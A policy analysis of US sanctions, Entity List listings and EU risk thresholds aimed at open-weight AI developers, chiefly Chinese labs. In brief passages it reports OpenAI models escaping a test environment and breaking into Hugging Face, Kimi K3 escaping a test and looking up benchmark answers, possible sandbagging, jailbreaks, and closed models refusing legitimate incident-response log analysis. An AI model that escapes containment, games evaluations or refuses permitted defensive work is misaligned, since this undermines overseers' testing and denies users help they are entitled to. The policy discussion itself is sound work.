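# Sanctions and risk-threshold designations against developers of open-weight AI models

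## What sanctions and designations are, and how open-weight developers became targets

A designation is a government's official naming of a person, company, product or AI model, which triggers set legal consequences. Sanctions, the most severe kind, ban dealings with the named party. In the United States they mostly work by blocking, in which the Treasury freezes any property the party has within US jurisdiction and forbids Americans to do business with it. In the last two years the United States has begun to use its various lists against AI developers, and much of the debate concerns Chinese companies that publish their models for anyone to download.

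The European Union also designates AI models. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model that crosses a threshold of training compute or capability is classified as posing systemic risk, and its provider takes on extra duties. The provider keeps its property and may continue selling the model. The United States instead lists companies for what they did, whom they serve, or the danger of relying on them as suppliers. It has not so far listed an AI developer for releasing weights above a risk threshold. The two systems are easy to confuse because in both an official names an AI company or its product.

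### What an open-weight developer publishes, and what it sells

Training an AI model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model does its task well. The finished weights are stored in a file, and the model consists of that file and some fairly standard software to run it. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the file, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. News reports often call such models "open source", although the developer usually does not release the training data.

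Closed developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI do not release their model weights. According to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), their customers send requests to a model on the developer's machines and pay through subscriptions, business licences and charges for each piece of text processed.

An incident from July 2026 illustrates the difference. OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an American company that stores open models for download. Hugging Face wanted to use an AI model to analyze the attackers' log, but the log was full of real attack commands, and the safeguards on closed models interfered because the labs could not tell an investigator from an attacker. According to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), the company turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai.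 It analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that would usually take days. Hugging Face ran the model on its own hardware, which kept the sensitive data there, and did not need Z.ai's approval or have to inform it.

Nobody can recall an open-weight model, because each download is a complete copy that works without contacting its developer. A host, meaning a company that stores a model for download or runs it as a service for customers, can take down its own copy, and the developer can decline to publish the next version. Neither step affects the copies other people have already downloaded. Anyone with a copy can also change it, and Uren points to research from May 2026 showing that people can quickly strip the safeguards from open-weight models. A government that acts after release has to act on companies and people, because it can't recall the downloaded copies.

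A developer that publishes a model's weights can still earn money from the model. Running a large model takes expensive chips and people who know how to use them, so many customers prefer to pay someone else to do it. The developer can sell access through its own API (application programming interface), which lets customers' software send requests to the model. It can also make hosting agreements with cloud companies, sign contracts to adapt and support the model for large firms, and raise money from investors. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two of the best-known Chinese developers, both want to list their shares, and DW reported in July 2026 that Moonshot planned to do so in Hong Kong before early 2027. Publishing the weights helps with all of this. Outsiders test and improve the model at no cost to the developer, and Z.ai's director of product, Zixuan Li, has described publication as a way of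 winning acceptance abroad.

A designation can lead a cloud company to drop a hosting agreement, a bank to refuse a payment and an investor to stay away, while the weights continue to circulate.

### Criterion, finding, consequences

A designation has three parts: a criterion, an official finding that someone meets it, and the legal consequences. On 24 November 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department added Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, to its Entity List, along with six companies tied to the cloud-computing firm Megaspeed. Alibaba develops the Qwen family of open models. The criterion, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), was a significant risk of diverting advanced computing hardware to unauthorised users or uses. After an investigation that began in 2024, the department found that all seven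 companies met this criterion. As a result, exporters now need a US government licence to send them AI chips or other controlled technology.

Alibaba's spokesperson called the listing erroneous, maintaining that Apex "has never diverted" restricted chips. Evidence could settle this factual dispute over the finding, but a developer that thought the criterion itself was wrong would need a different rule.

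An official accusation that carries no legal consequences is not a designation. In September 2026 the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from American models. The agencies recommended defences and did not forbid anyone to deal with the six companies, though a cautious customer might still avoid them.

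A government also has to choose whether to name a developer, a model or a category of models. If it names a developer, the listing can cover everything the company makes, including future models. But it may not cover a copy that an American firm has altered and renamed, because that copy belongs to somebody else. Naming the model avoids this problem, but someone must then decide how much retraining makes it a different model. The EU's systemic-risk class applies to models, and the duties fall on the provider. A government could instead name a category, such as all open-weight models from China. It would not need to trace who made each copy, but it would also cover developers whom nobody has accused of anything.

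Actual measures mix these approaches. The order barring DeepSeek from US civilian agencies names the company and also covers other firms' products built on its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026). *Prohibition on Use of DeepSeek on Intelligence Community Systems*, legislative text in the AGORA archive of AI laws, also targets one company's product, for removal from the national security systems of intelligence agencies and their contractors.

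Governments mainly use five instruments in this field. The Entity List forbids anyone to send a listed party items covered by US export rules without a licence. Financial sanctions block a party's property and cut the party off from American business. They usually rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), though a narrower 2022 statute, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act (PAIPA), covers stolen trade secrets. The information and communications technology and services (ICTS) rules let the Commerce Department prohibit transactions in technology tied to foreign adversaries, even between private parties. An order under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (a FASCSA order) excludes a supplier from federal systems and purchasing. Systemic-risk status in the EU requires the provider to test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and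 keep it secure. An analysis in Just Security adds two US lists of companies linked to China's military, and proposes a new executive order under IEEPA to authorize sanctions for copying American models.

The Entity List controls what goes to a listed company, whereas a downloaded model comes from the company. The Commerce Department listed Z.ai in January 2025, under its earlier name Zhipu, for helping China's military modernisation. A year and a half later, Hugging Face could still run Z.ai's model and describe the work in public. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* says an Entity List entry would "effectively cut off U.S. access". That seems too strong as a statement of law, though it may be closer to the truth about how nervous customers would react.

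### From shelved plans to listings

Most of the American ideas that surfaced in 2026 had already failed once. Axios, relying on unnamed sources, reported that officials considered four measures during 2025:

- The Commerce Department looked at putting several Chinese AI labs on the Entity List.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber director's office considered an advisory on threats from Chinese labs, which would in practice have discouraged American companies from using their technology.
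- The White House weighed an executive order that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they could guarantee security and accepted liability for a breach.
- In the summer, the Commerce Department circulated draft rules that would have used its supply-chain powers against Chinese open-source models.

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all four ideas. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser and a leading voice on that side, later left. This account comes from anonymous sources, at least some of whom probably had a stake in the dispute, so the details deserve some caution. But later events fit it fairly well, since three of the four ideas came back in some form.

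Part of what changed in the meantime was the accusation. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a "teacher" model and trains a "student" model to answer as the teacher did. Developers often do this with their own models to get one that is smaller and cheaper to run. In April 2026 the White House accused China of doing it to American models on an industrial scale. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, said there was "nothing open about supposedly open models" that came from such copying, and promised to explore ways of holding foreign entities accountable, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*.

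The first serious attempt at a listing that year used a different ground. By June, an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than a hundred other Chinese firms to the Entity List, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reported that the case against DeepSeek was that it supported China's military and intelligence services. The administration held the listing back to avoid friction with Beijing. DeepSeek's legal position therefore did not change, although officials had a criterion for listing it and had apparently found that it met that criterion.

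Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights on 27 July. On some tests the model matched or beat Anthropic's Claude at a fraction of the cost. Within days Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese model makers with sanctions, as SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) reported on 21 July. Bessent wrote that where covert, industrial-scale distillation amounted to theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table."

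The threat was narrower than it sounded. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports that the administration defended open-weight models and ordinary distillation in the same week that it accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model. The threat also did not rest on a finding that Kimi K3 was too dangerous to release. In a joint assessment published that week, British and American government evaluators rated the model's cyber capabilities significantly below those of other frontier models. Some people in the field also doubt that copying explains Kimi K3's quality, including Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, even though OpenAI has good reason to complain about distillation.

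By mid-October, no Entity List action over distillation had followed (CTB with Zhou Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, 2026). On 19 October, however, the US government sanctioned five Chinese companies connected to a former Google engineer over stolen trade secrets (OFAC, *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations*, 2026). None of the five was among the labs in the September advisory. On 20 October, the Department of Homeland Security published its DeepSeek order, which is dated 24 July and based on supply-chain risk. Private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek under the order (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026).

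As of early December 2026, the Apex listing of 24 November is the most recent one connected to an open-weight developer. It covers a subsidiary of Alibaba but not the parent company. Restrictions that name no developer can also hurt developers. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, and it expects that gap to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

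The United States has so far listed Zhipu for military ties, the five companies in October for trade-secret theft, DeepSeek for supply-chain risk and Apex for chip diversion. Distillation has led to threats and an advisory. None of these listings was based on exceeding a risk threshold or publishing weights.

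## What a designation is meant to achieve, and who favours it

People who want to designate the developers of open-weight models have at least four aims. Some want to deter companies from publishing dangerous weights, and some want to punish theft from American labs. Others worry about American businesses running insecure models, or want to slow China's AI developers down. Public proposals often mix these aims, but each depends on a different party changing its behaviour, so a listing that serves one can be useless for another.

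In the weeks after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, debated how far to intervene, with options including sanctions and trade bans. They backed off for the time being after Silicon Valley objected, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which draws on New York Times reporting.

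### Deterring the release of dangerous weights

A designation serves this purpose only if it changes the developer's mind before it publishes the model's weights. The developer of a closed model can still switch it off after release. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic disabled two of its models worldwide in June 2026 after the Commerce Department demanded a licence for foreign users. Moonshot could not do the same with Kimi K3, because anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it.

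The threat of a listing can only work if the developer knows in advance what would trigger it and stands to lose something it values. The United States has not tried a threat of this kind. The nearest evidence is Z.ai, which kept publishing models after the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List. According to a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, an American developer reported in September 2026 that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits on its own. It did so about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model whose developer had thought it too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees' report puts the cost of stripping the Z.ai model's safeguards at a few thousand dollars. The listing did not stop Z.ai from releasing a dangerous model, but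 this is weak evidence about whether such a threat would work, because the department had listed Z.ai for military ties and holding the model back would not have got the company off the list.

Officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. The best-known argument against such a ban comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in a statement Anthropic published on 27 July 2026. Amodei accepted that open weights may carry a higher risk of cyberattacks and biological attacks than closed models, but he argued that a ban on business use would do nothing about that risk because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses."

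Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, replies that malicious users have to get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face, or run the model on servers rented from a company such as Amazon or Google, and that these companies are subject to US law. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that a ban would drive a dangerous model underground, where fewer people would find it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so most people could not run it without renting hardware. MacCarthy admits that offshore hosts are largely out of reach, and wants cooperation with China to deal with them. His reply seems right about casual misuse, but it is much weaker against a well-funded hacking group that keeps a copy on its own machines.

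Amodei's argument also concerns what happens after release, so it has less force against measures that act earlier. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that sell access to models and have revenue above $20 million a year to make a separate agreement with Moonshot. The company evidently hopes to earn money from large hosts. If the US government announced beforehand that any model failing a certain test would lose the American market, Moonshot might delay publication or remove the dangerous capability first. The ban would still fall on legitimate businesses, but it would work by threatening Moonshot's expected revenue, so it would not need criminals to obey it.

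The effect of such a threat is hard to predict. The House Homeland Security Committee found that leading Chinese developers bear heavy losses with help from state investment funds and subsidised computing. It also noted that China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with international influence. A developer with such backing may not care much about American customers.

Amodei's own remedy is mandatory testing, before release, of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks (alignment means whether a model does what people intend). In June Anthropic had proposed letting the US government block frontier releases that fail independent safety tests, with penalties tied to global revenue, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). But as Axios points out, US regulators cannot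 directly control what a Chinese lab releases. Amodei agrees that effective testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because China would benefit too.

Dries Buytaert, the founder of the Drupal software project, defends open weights but would allow a government to block a release in rare cases. *Responsibility follows control*, published on dri.es, sets two conditions. Releasing the model must make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and blocking it must reduce the danger rather than move it to another country. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model that met the first condition. Z.ai's September model came later, but his standard is mass casualties or comparably systemic harm, and a model's skill at writing exploits does not by itself show that it could cause harm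 on that scale. A US designation of a Chinese developer would probably have more trouble meeting the second condition.

### Whether open weights help defenders

Restricting dangerous weights also hinders people who use them to defend computer systems. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and 22 other companies and groups made this case in an open letter of 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which later gained more than 200 further signatories. They concede that released weights carry real risks, but argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that outsiders can examine an open model and find its flaws, whereas a closed one can fail in ways they cannot detect.

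The best example on their side is Hugging Face's use of GLM 5.2 to analyse the July break-in. The company had first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work (Fortune, 2026). Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that open models let the team work "without asking anyone's permission." Although Delangue runs a business built on open models and has long opposed restricting them, the refusals did happen.

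People have read more into this episode than it supports. David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on AI, concluded that American models should have no limits on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Hugging Face expressly denies in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the case is an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised having a capable model vetted and ready on one's own hardware before an incident. Closed labs could also address the refusals by loosening restrictions for verified investigators, although the data would still leave the investigators' own systems.

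The episode is also poor evidence about the balance between attack and defence, because the intruder ran on OpenAI's closed models. Attackers use open-weight models too. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October, reportedly using a Chinese open-source penetration-testing tool running on a DeepSeek model.

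Amodei doubts that broad access generally favours defenders. In biology, his example, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a defence takes years. The gap is smaller in computer security, because a defender with the same model can find and patch a flaw the same day. Broad access therefore probably favours defenders more in some fields than in others. Amodei would use testing before release to settle the question, but tests measure what a model can do, and the balance also depends on how fast defenders can act.

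A designation's effects depend on the legal instrument. Z.ai's Entity List entry left Hugging Face free to use GLM 5.2, but a ban on hosting Chinese models might have removed it from the platform before Hugging Face could use it, unless the government exempted security work.

### Punishing theft

If the purpose is to punish theft, a designation has to hurt the company that copied and deter others from copying. It makes no difference whether the company publishes its weights. Blocking sanctions leave the copied model in circulation, so a government that chooses this purpose has to accept that people will go on using it.

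The two sides of the July dispute were closer on distillation than they sounded. The signatories of the industry letter defend ordinary distillation, but they accept that unlawful extraction from closed models is a legitimate concern and want "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" to address it. Amodei endorsed that remedy and called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. Neither side explained what a targeted framework would contain, though sanctions on one named company after a finding of theft would arguably qualify.

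Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* rejects even that, arguing that using national-security powers to enforce one company's intellectual property rights is an abuse. It says the company should instead complain to the International Trade Commission, a US agency that investigates unfair imports and can bar infringing products from the American market. An advantage of this route is that the accuser would have to prove its case, which matters because Moonshot denies distilling other companies' models.

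It also has drawbacks. An accuser would have to show that copying a model's answers violates patent, trademark, copyright or trade-secret law. A commission order would keep the product out of the United States but would not stop its use in China. Evidence also tends to come late. According to PPC Land, Anthropic says that the operations use large numbers of fake accounts and that it can often identify the relevant accounts only after a lot of distillation has happened. A government preparing sanctions faces the same delay, but sanctions can at least affect the company's other business abroad.

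### Protecting domestic users

Under such a measure, the American companies that build on Chinese models and the American hosts that supply them would have to change their behaviour. Amodei's point about malicious users does not apply, because the measure would protect legitimate US businesses.

The House Homeland Security Committee compares the situation to Huawei, whose network equipment a House committee warned about in 2012. Carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. A model is harder to find than a radio on a cell tower because someone can rename it and build it into another product. But the comparison is limited because a company that runs the model on its own machines sends no data to China.

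The fullest plan of this kind is Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (August 2026), by a former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department. The former official concedes that running a model locally protects data, but worries about what the model produces. The security firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when a prompt touched on topics politically sensitive in China. Code written for a start-up may later end up with a defence contractor.

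Under the plan, the government would first test Chinese models and publish the results. Officials and American developers would then write standards covering weaknesses such as hidden backdoors and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text the model reads. The standards would start as voluntary guidance and later become conditions for government contracts. Finally, the Commerce Department could use its ICTS powers to bar American firms from hosting the models that failed or sending requests to Chinese APIs. The former official wants testing to come first, arguing that a ban without published evidence looks arbitrary to businesses and allies.

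The earlier article in Just Security also proposes testing first, but it would require every model, American or Chinese, to pass tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control before entering the US market. It argues that China could hardly call this unfair, since China already screens every model offered to its own public, though for political content.

The two plans test for different dangers. The earlier article's tests cover harm a model could do in anyone's hands, while the August plan also covers whether the model is safe for the person using it. A model that writes secure, politically neutral code could still help someone make a weapon, while one full of Chinese government talking points could be too weak to threaten anyone. The August standards would apply to American models as well, but they include "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary", which makes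 it easier for Beijing to call them protectionist. The earlier article's tests avoid that problem but would do little for a company worried about bugs in its code.

Either plan would need a mandatory test, but the test in the White House's August framework is voluntary. The framework covers closed models that companies choose to submit and expressly excludes released open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A lobbyist told Axios that restricting Chinese models was a separate fight over access and procurement.

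### Slowing a rival's developers

A government that wants to slow China's developers has to cut off the resources they use. It can do this without persuading the developers themselves, but it must change the behaviour of chip sellers, data-centre operators outside China and the American labs whose models the developers copy.

Amodei's main concern is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for military superiority or repression, and he thinks this danger has nothing to do with open weights. The most dangerous model might be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to China's army. A June report by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, similarly separates the Chinese state's own use of AI from the dependence that grows as Chinese models spread abroad. Stopping American companies from using Kimi K3 might reduce that dependence, but it would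 not reduce the army's supply of chips.

The former official writing in Just Security wants to "degrade" China's developers directly, through tighter chip controls and sanctions on companies that distil American models. This fits badly with the plan's standards, which give a Chinese developer a reason to make its models safer because a model that passes can be sold. If the United States intends to weaken the developer regardless of how its models score, much of that reason disappears.

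There is some evidence that cutting off inputs works. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because American labs had become better at blocking distillation, a person familiar with the matter told The Business Times. New US limits on Chinese access to overseas computing, which took effect on 19 November, could push the release into 2027. The limits apply to Chinese companies generally, and private firms do the blocking, so neither measure is a designation of Z.ai. The delay may also matter less than it appears, since Z.ai released a much smaller model that month and says a new design lets that model match others roughly three to four times its size.

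Critics think slowing a rival is the wrong aim. An essay from Brookings argues that the best response to foreign competition is to innovate faster, and that bans weaken the incentive to do so and invite retaliation. Its example is electric cars, where punitive US tariffs keep Chinese vehicles out and prices have risen. This is a good objection to shutting Chinese AI models out of the American market, but it applies less to chip controls, which slow American developers' competitors without removing them.

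### The charge against the closed labs

Sacks instead attributes the whole campaign to commercial self-interest. He wrote in July that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition." He has since accused Amodei of regulatory capture, by using fear of AI to win rules that only Anthropic can easily comply with (Fortune, 2026). An unnamed source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months, leading labs or their allies would propose a way to ban open-source models.

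Amodei replies that Anthropic has never advocated such a ban and that protecting American AI companies from competition "has never been my goal," though he accepts that a ban would have that effect. But even without a ban on open weights as a category, a crackdown on distillation and chips would fall on DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, which compete with Anthropic on price. Amodei would, however, exempt less capable models, including those of start-ups and universities, from mandatory tests, which would remove part of the burden Sacks has in mind.

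OpenAI's position is less clear. It signed the letter a few days late, along with Google, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. But OpenAI's Dean Ball has argued that open-weight models discourage investment in frontier development, which the International Center for Law & Economics disputes.

The letter's signatories have interests of their own. Nvidia sells more chips when open models are more widely used, as Shepard (2026) notes. DoorDash, another signatory, is one of three companies from which the House committees investigating American firms' use of Chinese models requested documents. These interests are a reason to check the evidence each company supplies, particularly a lab's claim that a competitor has copied it, but they do not determine whether a given measure would work.

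### Which instrument fits which purpose

The most common mismatch is proposing an Entity List designation out of concern that Americans are using Chinese models. The earlier Just Security article calls this idea puzzling because it applies export controls to imports.

| Purpose | Who must change behaviour | Instrument that reaches them | Typical mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deter the release of dangerous weights | The developer, before it publishes | Required tests before release, with a penalty announced in advance | Listing the developer once the weights are out |
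| Punish theft | The company that copied, and others tempted to copy | Blocking sanctions after a finding of theft, or a trade commission order | Restricting open weights in general |
| Protect domestic users | American companies, hosts and government agencies | ICTS rules for private firms, FASCSA orders for federal systems | An Entity List entry (the commonest mismatch) |
| Slow a rival's developers | Chip sellers, overseas data centres and American labs | Chip export controls, the Entity List and safeguards against distillation | Forbidding Americans to use the rival's models |

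## Setting the risk threshold

To deter dangerous releases, a government needs a threshold that developers can check their models against before they publish. It can base the threshold on the amount of computation used in training, on tests of what the finished model can do, or on an official's overall judgment.

### Counting training compute

The usual estimate of training compute is C ≈ 6 × N × D. C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The 6 comes from the work done per token. Each parameter takes about two operations when the model makes a prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more when the training software works out how to correct it. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released with open weights in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion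 tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

Llama is therefore above a threshold of 10^25 and below one of 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes how governments have used both. The EU AI Act uses 10^25 to identify systemic-risk models. The US AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 used 10^26 to decide which model weights needed an export licence. It exempted open weights, so it would not have covered Llama at any size, and the Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025. The framework is a weak precedent for listing an open-weight developer because it was meant to keep foreigners from getting weights that a company had not released.

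Mixture-of-experts models use only part of the network for each token, so N in the formula should count only the active parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 2.8 trillion parameters in total, but the model uses only 16 of its 896 "experts" for each token, which leaves 104 billion parameters active. If Moonshot had used as many training tokens as Meta did, the formula would give 9.7 × 10^24, just under the EU line. Using the total parameter count by mistake would give 2.6 × 10^26, above both lines.

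K3's token count is unconfirmed, but its training compute would pass 10^25 FLOP at about 16 trillion tokens and 10^26 FLOP at about 160 trillion. Moonshot trained its much smaller Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens in 2025, so K3 most likely falls between the two thresholds.

Compute is the easiest criterion to apply. Anyone who knows a model's parameter count and the number of tokens it was trained on can calculate it in a minute, and a developer can do so before training starts. Outsiders can get the parameter count from the weights file, but the token count has to come from the developer or from an estimate of how many chips the developer ran and for how long.

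The errors are large, though. Kimi K2 has 32 billion active parameters, which implies about 3 × 10^24 training operations, less than a third of the EU threshold. But Moonshot trained K2 further to make Kimi K2 Thinking, which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found was the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025. Llama, an older and weaker model, is well over the threshold. A commenter on the forum post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* says Llama's developer used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods.

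A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated quickly. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put models from different years on a single capability scale and estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two, which is below both thresholds.

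Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that an Anthropic employee confirmed that the figure includes the later stages of training, and worries about what this means for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replies that Anthropic's strongest models could still be above 10^26, since Kaplan wrote only "most". So a 10^26 threshold might still catch the very best models, but it would probably miss the ones slightly behind them, including the best open-weight models.

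Developers can also get round a compute threshold, especially one that counts only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning, which then rewards the model for completing tasks, can add a lot of capability. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive Claude Sonnet models predicted text almost equally well after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Developers can also use distillation, because the operations used to train the teacher model don't count towards the student's total. A compute threshold is therefore easiest to avoid for the developers that Washington accuses of copying.

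Compute is still useful. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends updating compute thresholds over time and combining them with other measures. Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. That is far too many to sanction, but a reasonable list of models to consider testing.

### Testing what the model can do

CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after Moonshot announced the model and four days before the company's own deadline for publishing the weights.

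One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model as of June. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

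The evaluators also had K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

UK AISI and CAISI acknowledge the limits of their tests. The way Moonshot hosted K3 restricted which tests they could run, so their estimate of its overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Ten attempts are also too few to measure a success rate precisely. At 95% confidence, one success in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%, and six in ten with a true rate from about 26% to 88%. If the legal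 threshold were a 30% success rate, these results could not show for certain that K3 was below it or that the closed model was above it.

Results also depend on how much computation the model may use. The evaluators stopped each attempt on the network at 100 million tokens, and UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that raising such caps changes the measured ability of AI agents. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model for as long as they can pay for it. The choice of tasks also affects results. The security company Irregular ran K3 on its own machines. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports strong results on short technical tasks and particular skill at turning partial access into a complete attack.

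CAISI tested DeepSeek's models more broadly, comparing three of them in September 2025 with four American models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software-engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI also sent the models openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a prompt worded to get past a model's refusals. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of these requests, and the American models with 8%.

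This kind of testing is inexpensive compared with most regulation. The former official writing in Just Security estimates that $60 million a year would give CAISI a robust testing capacity, including regular evaluations of Chinese models. Speed is more of a problem, and the delay isn't always technical. According to the same article, CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leadership could not decide what to do.

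Developers can also game capability tests. They can train a model on a public benchmark to raise its score or, if a high score brings a penalty, train it to do badly. Sometimes the model itself makes the result unreliable. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 broke out of a test environment in August and looked up a benchmark's answers online. Evaluators can reduce these problems by keeping some tasks secret and reading the logs, but then the developer can't run the same test before publishing the model.

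### Why refusals should not count

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the government tests. Even if they had, that should have counted for little in an official's decision about whether the weights were dangerous.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filters and account checks that surround a closed one. They can also remove its refusals, because these are learned behaviour stored in the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research showing that users can weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they train it further, and that standard tests often miss the change.

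Evaluators should therefore test an open-weight model with its refusals removed and after a realistic amount of further training. CAISI's 94% and 8% figures are useful to a company that wants to offer customers a chatbot, but they are little help in judging what a determined attacker could do with the weights, because the attacker would remove the refusals anyway.

Removing dangerous material from the training data works differently, because a model that never learned something has no hidden ability to uncover. Someone has to teach it, which takes data and skill. That barrier isn't permanent either, but a test can measure how much difference it makes.

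### Leaving it to an official

All the US listings of AI developers so far rest on an official's overall judgement. So did the Commerce Department's earlier decision, in June 2024, to prohibit the products of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. According to Just Security, the department considered the risk unacceptable however well the products worked, because Russian law can compel a company to help the intelligence services and antivirus software has deep access to its users' machines.

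An official making such a decision needs evidence about ownership, law and customers, some of it secret, but no laboratory. The process mostly takes investigators' time and argument between departments. Officials can also consider facts that no benchmark measures, such as a contract with an army.

This kind of review can designate too many developers or too few. If being subject to a hostile government's law is enough, every developer in China qualifies, including those that publish harmless models. Officials can also decline to act for reasons unrelated to the danger, as when the administration held back the DeepSeek listing in June to avoid friction with Beijing. A developer cannot train its model to pass such a review, but it can lobby, restructure its ownership or count on diplomatic relations improving.

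A listing based on a judgement about the company, such as Z.ai's for military ties, gives the developer no reason to change its model. That is the bigger weakness if the aim is to deter dangerous releases.

The official will need to use some judgement even with a good test, because a score can't be used to tell who would use the model or how fast defenders could respond. It seems better for the official to judge those questions after the test, and give written reasons, than to use judgement in place of the test.

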